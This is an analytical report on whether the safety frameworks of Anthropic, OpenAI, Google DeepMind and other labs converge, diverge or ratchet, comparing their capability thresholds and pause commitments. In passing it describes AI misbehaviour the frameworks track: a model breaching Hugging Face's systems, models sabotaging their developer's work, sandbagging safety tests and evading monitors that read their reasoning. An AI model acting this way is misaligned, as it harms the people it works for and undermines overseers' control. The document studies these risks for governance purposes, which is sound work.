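# Do the safety frameworks of rival AI labs converge, diverge or ratchet?

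## What safety frameworks are and how they could influence one another

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will deal with severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. The developer names the abilities it considers dangerous, describes how it will test for them, lists the protections it will add if a model has them, and states who in the company decides.

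METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

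The companies that write safety frameworks compete with one another. A lab that tightens its framework might shame its rivals into doing the same. It might also become slower than its rivals and loosen its framework again. Or the frameworks might become similar for reasons that have little to do with competition.

### What a framework contains

METR breaks the documents down into nine elements, which are easiest to follow in roughly the order in which a lab would use them.

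A framework starts with a list of risk areas. Most of the twelve companies cover help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and half of them cover the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend), while Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. For each area, the lab then describes one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it commits to doing more. Google DeepMind calls these "Critical Capability Levels", and OpenAI has two tiers, High and Critical.

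The lab runs evaluations, typically during training, before release and after it, to learn whether a model has reached a threshold. A model that does poorly in a careless test may do much better when a determined attacker uses it, so seven of the twelve companies also commit to drawing out the model's full ability when they test it.

The frameworks then set out safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Others restrict the model in use by training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting who has access. Nine of the frameworks have conditions for halting a release if the safeguards are not ready, and eight have conditions for halting development.

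The rest of a framework covers governance. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves decisions about training and release, and at OpenAI an internal advisory group reviews the threat models behind the thresholds. All twelve companies also explain how they will update their frameworks. OpenAI (2023) introduced the Preparedness Framework as a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for the RSP.

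METR finds all nine elements in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. xAI's has six, and lacks conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out full capability, and a schedule for evaluations. METR recorded only whether each element is present, so its count does not show that the frameworks have become much the same. For example, it counts both OpenAI and xAI as having capability thresholds, but OpenAI writes that it does "not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, while xAI writes of thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

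### One commitment, step by step

Most frameworks centre on the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model can do X, the lab will not proceed without safeguard Y. Anthropic's rule on weapons in version 2.2 of the RSP (May 2025) is a fairly simple case.

The "if" condition was that a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Since October 2024, the policy had required staff to make a positive case that a model was still far enough below this threshold, so Anthropic did not have to prove that the model had reached it before acting.

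The "then" was a package of measures called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It included classifiers, which are separate systems that screen what users type and what the model answers, and tighter protection of the weights. The package was based on a general pledge in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which commits the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless it has measures that keep the risk acceptable.

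Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025, but the condition for doing so had proved harder to judge than its wording suggests. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though the tests do not establish that it is high either. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. In unclear cases the company applied the safeguards as a precaution. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the condition of an if-then commitment has been met, even though the wording looks automatic, and a lab under commercial pressure could interpret the condition in its own favour without changing the text.

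OpenAI's equivalent, which METR quotes, requires safeguards before release once a model reaches the High threshold. At the Critical threshold, it also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

### The versions so far

The dates below come from the lists that Anthropic (2026) and Google DeepMind keep on their websites, from the changelog in the latest RSP, and from OpenAI's documents. For Meta, xAI and Microsoft, the table gives the document in force when METR made its comparison.

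| Lab | Framework | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (Sept 2023), 2.0 (Oct 2024), 2.1 (Mar 2025), 2.2 (May 2025), 3.0 (Feb 2026), 3.1 and 3.2 (Apr 2026), 3.3 (May 2026), 3.4 (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (Dec 2023), 2 (Apr 2025); rewrite announced Aug 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (May 2024), 2.0 (Feb 2025), 3.0 (Sept 2025), 3.1 (Apr 2026) |
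| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | In force Dec 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | In force Dec 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | In force Dec 2025 |

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety framework in under three years, Google DeepMind four and OpenAI two. When a lab seldom revises its framework, there are few chances to observe whether rivals influence it.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting version 2 of its framework, most of which dates back to 2023. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI suspected that another upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating two weeks later, when the company was still applying the framework of April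 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current practice in November, but version 3 does not appear to have come out by early December.

OpenAI and Microsoft each have a document called the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI published its version in May 2026 as a separate document from the Preparedness Framework, which it says remains the foundation. The new document shows how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the RSP.

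### Two predictions about competition

Anthropic has made the hopeful prediction most explicitly. It says it hoped that publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would encourage other companies to introduce similar policies, giving firms an incentive to improve their safeguards instead of weakening them. It hoped that these shared practices might then become voluntary standards or inform legislation. This idea is usually called a "race to the top", the term Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for the aim of making AI companies compete on safety.

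Neither text explains where the incentive comes from. Presumably customers, prospective employees, legislators or perhaps the press have to reward the more careful lab or embarrass the less careful one. If nobody does, a rival has no competitive reason to follow.

Anthropic believes the prediction came partly true, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months, and some companies later built classifiers against bioweapons requests. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight, so "a few months" describes OpenAI better. The dates are also consistent with a more mundane explanation, that the labs took up an idea METR was already promoting. Writing a first framework also demands fairly little of a company, whereas the race to the top predicts that labs will keep matching one another even once their commitments become burdensome.

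The pessimistic prediction comes in two versions, and Anthropic is again a source for both. Amodei warns of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives", in which each lab trims its safeguards to keep up with its rivals because safeguards take time and put off customers. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which the risk to the world depends on every developer. If one lab paused to put safeguards in place while others pressed on without them, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

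The collective-action argument assumes that rivals would carry on regardless of what one lab does, while the race to the top assumes that they respond to its example. Both assumptions can't hold for the same commitment at the same time, but they could hold for different commitments, as Anthropic's experience suggests. It could meet the ASL-3 standard by itself. For the highest level of security, it cites a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. If the difference depends on how demanding a commitment is, less demanding commitments should spread from lab to lab while more demanding ones stall, become conditional on what rivals do, or disappear. If simple commercial pressure were the explanation instead, labs would also weaken safeguards they could easily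 maintain.

Anthropic looks good if there is a race to the top, because it went first, and the collective-action argument gives it a respectable reason for promising less. Its claims may still be true, but the dates and texts should count for more than the company's account of its motives.

### What each pattern would leave in the record

Frameworks converge when their requirements become more alike and diverge when they become less alike, whether those requirements get stronger or weaker. In a ratchet, each move in one direction is kept and becomes the starting point for the next. In this report, that direction is toward stronger requirements unless otherwise specified. A race to the top is the causal claim that competition leads labs to match or exceed one another's safety commitments, and a race to the bottom is the claim that competition leads labs to weaken them.

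Labs' frameworks can converge whether their commitments get stronger or weaker. Suppose we could score two labs on the strength of one commitment, and they start at 4 and 8 out of ten. They could both end at 8, at 4 or at 6. All three outcomes are complete convergence, but only the first fits a race to the top. The second fits a race to the bottom, and in the third, one lab has strengthened its commitment while the other has weakened its own.

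| Pattern | Who moves first | What rivals do next | Does a raised commitment later fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Any lab, or several at once after an outside push | Revise towards the same requirements | It may or may not |
| Divergence | Any lab | Stay put, or revise in another direction | It may or may not |
| Upward ratchet | Any lab | Need not react | No |
| Downward ratchet | Any lab | Need not react | Yes, and the lab does not restore it |
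| Race to the top | A lab that strengthens a commitment | Match or exceed it | Not while rivals keep pace |
| Race to the bottom | A lab that weakens a commitment or releases without it | Weaken theirs to keep up | Yes |

The upward ratchet is the easiest of these to refute, since one clear case of a lab lowering a commitment it had earlier raised disproves the strict version. It is also somewhat unclear what would stop a lab from doing so. Under the current RSP, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them, and the company publishes them with a changelog. The same procedure applies whether a change strengthens or weakens the policy.

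The races are harder to establish because the order of events does not show what caused them. When two labs add similar thresholds in the same year, the second may have copied the first, or both may have been drawing on the same regulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, has its signatories define risk tiers by what models can do.

### Topics, wording and conduct

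The topics a framework covers, the strength of its wording and what the lab actually does can each change without the others. A score out of ten does not show which of them has changed.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework shows that a framework can improve its coverage of topics without making firmer commitments. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the AI-safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) thought the new text was better organised and welcomed its prominent treatment of misaligned models in use inside the company, which the beta had covered in a single sentence. He also noted that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A count of topics would show a gain in April 2025, but an assessment of firm promises would not.

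A lab's conduct can lag behind its written framework. Anthropic reported that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval had run out. Version 2.0 of the RSP then lengthened the interval to six months, to avoid rushed testing. The lapse was trivial, but the policy changed to accommodate the practice, and comparing the texts alone would not show that.

More recently, companies have taken precautions beyond those their written frameworks require. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It presented these steps as part of an approach that goes beyond its current framework. On 30 November,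 Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Version 3.4 of the RSP leaves Anthropic free to pause in cases its commitments do not cover. Both companies held back work on their most advanced models in the same year that Anthropic gave up an unconditional pledge in its framework and OpenAI left its own framework unchanged.

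## How the thresholds for dangerous capability changed

Capability thresholds determine when the rest of a safety framework applies. If a lab rewords a threshold so that fewer models cross it, the lab has promised less, even if every safeguard stays the same. Labs have made some thresholds harder to cross and others easier, occasionally in the same revision.

The table below compares OpenAI's beta with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), the second generation of Anthropic's policy with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) with Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). (Google DeepMind is Google's AI lab, and the latest version uses the parent company's name.)

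| Version | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta (Dec 2023) | High: helps "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" | Critical: exploits flaws "across all software projects" | Critical: can "conduct AI research fully autonomously" |
| OpenAI, version 2 (Apr 2025) | High: helps "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Critical: exploits flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Critical: produces a new model generation "in 1/5th the wall-clock time" |
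| Anthropic, version 2 (2024–25) | Helps people with "basic STEM backgrounds" | No threshold | Can "significantly advance AI development" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" | No threshold | Replaces all its researchers, or brings "double the rate of progress" |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 (Feb 2025) | Helps "a low-resourced actor" cause "a mass casualty event" | Cuts attackers' costs by "an order of magnitude or more" | Speeds up progress "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" |
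| Google, version 3.1 (Apr 2026) | Helps "low to medium resourced actors" do harm "at severe scale" | Helps attackers enough to do harm "at severe scale" | Speeds up progress "from historical rates" |

### Biological and chemical weapons

The labs agree most about biology. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, compares the wording used by six of the Forum's members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six have a version of the same core threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources they could use. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift", where "uplift" means the help that a model adds. As an industry body, the Forum has some interest in finding a consensus, but the wording it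 quotes supports this finding.

The six companies agree on which scenario to watch for, but much less on where to set the threshold. They write of "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Forum concedes that each developer must judge for itself how much help that means. They also measure the help against different baselines. Anthropic compared a model with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Amazon uses whatever else is publicly available. The choice of baseline matters more as time passes, because if the baseline moves forward every year, each new model may seem to add little to what people already have while the absolute danger keeps growing. Fixing the baseline to one year prevents this, though the Forum worries that it may be too inflexible in the long run.

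Amazon and Meta add the condition that the model must help people carry out the work "reliably" or "consistently". Microsoft divides the danger into three tiers, rating help for someone with a scientific education as High and help for a low-skilled person as Critical. These tiers closely follow those in OpenAI's beta framework, and Microsoft probably borrowed them. Microsoft was still using them at the time of the Forum's comparison, a month after OpenAI had replaced the beta.

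OpenAI's revision made its biological thresholds harder to cross in two ways. In the 2023 beta, a model also counted as High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. In version 2, help for experts appears only at Critical, and only if the threat is "highly dangerous". A model that helped experts design a new but milder agent, and was of no use to novices, was therefore High in the beta but now crosses no threshold. The Critical threshold also changed, so a model that enabled anyone to create a known threat was Critical in the beta but would now be High. The fixed 2021 baseline has the opposite effect, because it keeps the threshold from becoming harder to cross as ordinary software improves.

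Anthropic has barely changed its core threshold, but it has revised the more demanding one above it. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. It revised the equivalent threshold in May 2026, saying only that it wanted to "better track the threat model of concern". The current version concerns well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, and if the resulting weapon could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

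It is unclear whether the new threshold is stricter than the 2025 one. A model might cross it sooner, because a private team is a less capable user than a state programme. But replacing a world-class specialist is harder than giving substantial help. The new threshold is at least more concrete, and an expert could argue about whether a particular model meets it.

Google DeepMind made its threshold more abstract. In version 2.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly assist a low-resourced actor with scientific protocols, making the actor substantially more able to cause mass casualties. In version 3.1, the model has to help low to medium resourced actors in "reference scenarios", adding expected harm "at severe scale". Google does not define "severe" in the glossary it added to that version, whereas OpenAI defines it as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds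 of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The missing definition became more of a problem in April 2026, when Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels. These thresholds sit below the Critical Capability Levels and are meant to capture harm that is "significant but not severe". The biological one covers the same low to medium resourced actors as its critical counterpart and differs only in how serious the harm would be. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the earlier warning and recommended it to other companies, but complained that Google does not explain what separates significant from severe harm in practice. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell how much earlier the warning would come.

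### Cyberattack

OpenAI made its cyber thresholds easier to cross. In the beta version of its framework, a model was Critical if it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in all software projects, without human help. Hardly any system could ever meet that condition if it were taken literally. Version 2 replaced "all software projects" with "many hardened real-world critical systems".

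On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It later confirmed the rating, explaining that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. That description fits the 2025 wording much better than the 2023 wording. Astra might still have qualified under the 2023 beta, because both versions also cover a model that plans and executes novel attacks when given only a broad goal. Even so, the revision made it harder for OpenAI to argue that its most capable model fell short of the Critical threshold.

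OpenAI had also written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before the update.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, had two cyber thresholds. One covered models that drastically reduced the cost of attacking organisations with limited security, for example by automating the whole attack. The other covered models that made high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. Version 3.1 has a single threshold, for models that help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". It drops the tenfold figure and the separate mention of poorly defended organisations. A model that let criminals cheaply attack thousands of small firms was clearly covered by version 2.0, but is now covered only if Google considers the combined damage severe.

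Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has no threshold for cyberattack. The four thresholds in version 3.4 of its policy cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic could still discuss cyberattacks in its Risk Reports, because the policy lists only the minimum set of threats those reports must cover. A model with Astra's cyber abilities would cross OpenAI's highest threshold, but those abilities alone would not make it cross any of Anthropic's.

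### Automated AI research

The labs worry about automated AI research because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could produce new dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. All three have thresholds for this capability and have rewritten them more heavily than any others.

OpenAI originally treated research ability as one part of "model autonomy", along with a model's ability to survive and copy itself outside the company's control. A model was Critical if it could conduct AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a way to double computing efficiency. In version 2 of the framework, self-improvement has its own category. A model is High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it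 cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth for several months. OpenAI's example is making as much progress as it did from o1 to o3 in four weeks. One autonomous discovery might have been enough for Critical in 2023, so the current threshold looks considerably higher.

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 for systems that could significantly advance AI development, then split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate entry-level research work. The upper level covered models that could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

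The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, soon became difficult to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole scheme. By version 3.4, the threshold for automated research was met if Anthropic's models either could substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or had dramatically accelerated progress.

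A model that could do only entry-level research would no longer meet this threshold. The timing looks convenient, but the change is only partly a weakening. Anthropic had tied AI R&D-4 mainly to the danger that its own models would sabotage the company's work from within, and version 3.4 has a separate threshold for that danger. That threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act independently and deceptively. A model could plausibly meet that description before it could fully replace a junior researcher. Anthropic also acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research.

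Google DeepMind changed fewer words. In version 2.0, a model crossed the lower threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.1 requires that the model "has been used" to do so and that the acceleration is "from historical rates", with no dates or example of a doubling. Removing "can" may be as important as removing those figures. Google could previously conclude from tests that a model was able to speed up research before anyone had used it that way, but now the speed-up must already have happened.

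Google's upper threshold used to describe the full automation of AI research at a competitive cost. It now describes a model that can do the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable" cost. A model that could replace every researcher at three times the price would cross Anthropic's threshold, which allows a factor of five, but Google could reasonably say that the cost isn't comparable.

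### A model that speeds up research 1.8 times

A made-up case shows how much the wording matters. A lab uses a new model throughout its research, which makes AI progress 1.8 times as fast as it was before models contributed much. The model still needs human researchers to direct it, and nothing else has changed.

| Threshold | What it takes to cross it | Does the model cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI beta, High | Novel research tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Almost certainly |
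| OpenAI beta, Critical | Research with no human involvement | No |
| OpenAI version 2, High | The effect of a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Probably |
| OpenAI version 2, Critical | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time | No |
| Anthropic version 2.1, lower level | Full automation of entry-level research | The speed alone does not settle it |
| Anthropic version 3.0 | Two years of progress in one | No, on the reading that Anthropic later confirmed |
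| Anthropic version 3.4 | Twice the rate of progress | No, unless Anthropic expects it to get there |
| Google DeepMind version 2.0 | Substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x" | Borderline |
| Google version 3.1 | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" | Probably, depending on the baseline |

OpenAI's four-week example implies that a generation of models used to take twenty weeks. If so, it would now take about eleven. The model is well past halfway to Anthropic's doubling but far from OpenAI's Critical level.

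Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, and progress compounds. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. At 1.8 times the rate, the gain is 9 to the power of 1.8, or about 52-fold, which is a large acceleration by ordinary standards but still below the threshold.

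Version 3.0 was less clear. Anthropic had written of compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, and readers pointed out that this could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. On that reading, the hypothetical model might have crossed the threshold. Research also depends on other things, such as computing power, so researchers might have to become more than twice as productive for progress to run 1.8 times as fast. In version 3.1 Anthropic ruled out the productivity reading. It called this a clarification of what it had meant all along, which may well be true, but the clarified threshold is harder to cross than a doubling of productivity.

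The July 2026 revision settled another ambiguity in the same direction. Suppose the rate of progress would have halved without AI, perhaps because computing power had stopped growing so fast, but a model made research 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Progress would then run at 1.25 times its old rate. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, even though the model more than doubled the pace. It reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that the overall trend may simply continue if other factors keep slowing progress. This is a sensible account of that danger, but it means a lab could come to depend on AI for most of its progress without crossing the threshold.

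Whether the model crosses Google's threshold depends on the baseline. Measured against 2020–2024, 1.8 times is just short of the old example, but since "e.g." does not mark a strict cut-off, a cautious reviewer could have decided that the model crossed. The new wording gives no figure, so the model might cross more easily. However, "historical rates" could come to include recent years in which AI had already sped up research. If progress was running at 1.5 times its old pace by then, the new model would add only a fifth, which a reviewer might not call substantial. Removing the number therefore gave more of the decision to whoever interprets the threshold, without clearly raising or lowering it.

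### Risk areas added and dropped

The labs have also changed which dangers have thresholds. They disagree most clearly about persuasion. OpenAI began by tracking four areas (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy), with four levels of risk in each, from Low to Critical. For persuasion, a model was rated High if it could match a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

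Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion as a tracked category and kept only the High and Critical levels. OpenAI explained that the lower levels had played no part in its decisions. This is a reasonable account of the beta version, in which decisions depended on whether a model reached High. But the Low and Medium definitions had also given readers a rough idea of how far a model was from High.

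OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet these criteria, that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions, and that the company would address it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, and warned readers not to rely on the company's list of changes.

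OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed the five criteria. Meta's framework covers fewer areas than the beta version of OpenAI's did, so OpenAI appears to have learned from a rival and ended up covering less. This is a fairly clear counterexample to the usual argument that imitation between labs is a reason for optimism.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, in September 2025. The threshold, which Google labels exploratory, covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google expects the harm to come relatively slowly and thinks that society could defend itself. It gives both as reasons against the most expensive security measures, but it still included manipulation in the framework. OpenAI, which also looks to society for many of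 the solutions, had dropped the persuasion threshold from its Preparedness Framework five months earlier.

OpenAI has since covered manipulation again, in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI notes there that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Its other framework still leaves manipulation out.

Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their commitments on self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for it that automatically triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing, because it no longer believed the abilities it had originally described were dangerous enough. Six months later OpenAI moved self-replication from its tracked areas to a new list of research categories, saying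 the threat was not yet understood well enough. These changes made the two frameworks more alike, though neither lab gave competition as its reason.

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list. It argued that the necessary expertise is classified, that materials are hard to obtain, and that the risk cannot be fully studied outside government. Anthropic's weapons thresholds now mention only chemical and biological weapons, while Google's still include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

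All three frameworks now give more attention to misalignment, in different forms. Anthropic has its threshold for high-stakes settings, and OpenAI's research categories include "sandbagging", where a model underperforms in safety tests, and undermining safeguards. Google's second Tracked Capability Level covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out that it will significantly undermine human control.

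This last threshold comes mostly from version 2.0, which had a Critical Capability Level with almost the same wording, called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. Google has moved it down a tier, from severe harm to significant harm. Version 2.0 also had a second level, for models that could undermine control without being caught even by a monitor reading their reasoning, and version 3.1 has no equivalent. However, Google now describes a process of regular risk assessments for models that reach the lower tier, including when it uses them internally, whereas before it had only sketched an approach. The Tracked Capability Levels therefore add one new threshold and demote an existing one, although the GovAI post largely treats them as a pure gain.

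### Do vaguer thresholds reflect immature measurement?

Labs have removed numbers from their rules about when to test, as well as from the thresholds themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of later improvements had accumulated. The fourfold figure now appears only in the policy's changelog. The beta version of OpenAI's framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2 instead covers any deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that the company's existing safeguards do not address.

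The labs reasonably explain that the science was never good enough to support such precision. Anthropic's first policy required a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute, so that a model would trigger action well before it became dangerous. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with any confidence. It relied on rough estimates and dropped the figure. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or indicate danger too early.

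OpenAI pointed out another weakness of compute triggers in 2025: advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with much less training than before. A model might then become dangerous without its compute having doubled, and a lab that strictly followed the old rule could miss it. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers computing power an imperfect proxy for risk, and prefers thresholds that describe what a model can do. The labs replaced compute triggers with capability thresholds, which are less precise but more directly related to the danger.

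The explanation works less well for Google's "2x". All three labs have difficulty measuring how fast AI research is going, and Anthropic admits that its threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". Yet Anthropic responded by adding detail. It specified a doubling, explained how to calculate it, and chose as the baseline the fastest progress it had seen over at least three generations of models. OpenAI introduced its figure of one fifth in the same area. Google also writes that it may judge this threshold using information about how much it has accelerated its own research, so it presumably has some idea of the ratio. Google gave "2x" only as an example, introduced by "e.g.", so the figure bound the company to very little, but it let outsiders ask why an acceleration of two and a half times did not count.

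Poor measurement does not by itself favour the lab. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares successive frameworks line by line, found that 75% of the changes it traced weakened or removed a commitment, but a vague commitment is not necessarily a weak one. When tests are unreliable, a lab can require proof that a model is safely below the threshold, as Anthropic did in October 2024. A vague threshold that puts the burden of proof on the lab may well catch more models than an exact one that applies only after a test has shown the danger.

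## What the labs promise to do when a threshold is crossed

In 2023, the best-known commitment tied to a capability threshold was Anthropic's promise to pause its own progress until its safeguards caught up. Anthropic has since withdrawn that promise. OpenAI and Meta have rewritten their release rules, and Google requires a written argument that a dangerous model is safe enough to deploy.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

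The first version of the RSP, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safety procedures. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their deployment, or both, if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow those procedures. Such a pause could have been long. Anthropic warned that the higher levels might require research breakthroughs, because developers generally could not yet give positive evidence that a model was safe.

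People have since argued about how firm this promise was. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the ASL scheme "implicitly requires" a temporary halt to training. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP, which gave readers good reason to take it for a firm promise.

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made pausing the last of several steps. A new section, "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", covered cases in which a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. By then "ASL" meant a set of safeguards rather than a class of model. Each set had a deployment standard, which covered misuse by people with access to the model, and a security standard, which covered theft of the weights.

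Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would begin with interim measures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve measures that were faster or simpler to implement than the full standard, provided they gave the same level of assurance. For example, Anthropic could block certain answers, switch to a weaker model for one subject, or move the model's weights to an isolated network. Among measures that met the safety criteria, it would choose the one that changed the customer's experience least.

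If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable as the one it could not yet secure. This pause was narrower than the one in the 2023 text, because Anthropic could resume training once it met the security standard, even if the deployment safeguards were not ready. That is reasonable where the risk is public misuse, since outsiders cannot misuse an unreleased model unless they steal it. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

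Anthropic stopped writing its safeguards so far in advance. In 2023 it promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. By version 2.2 of its policy, it promised only to describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. When it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it had not set out what ASL-4 would involve.

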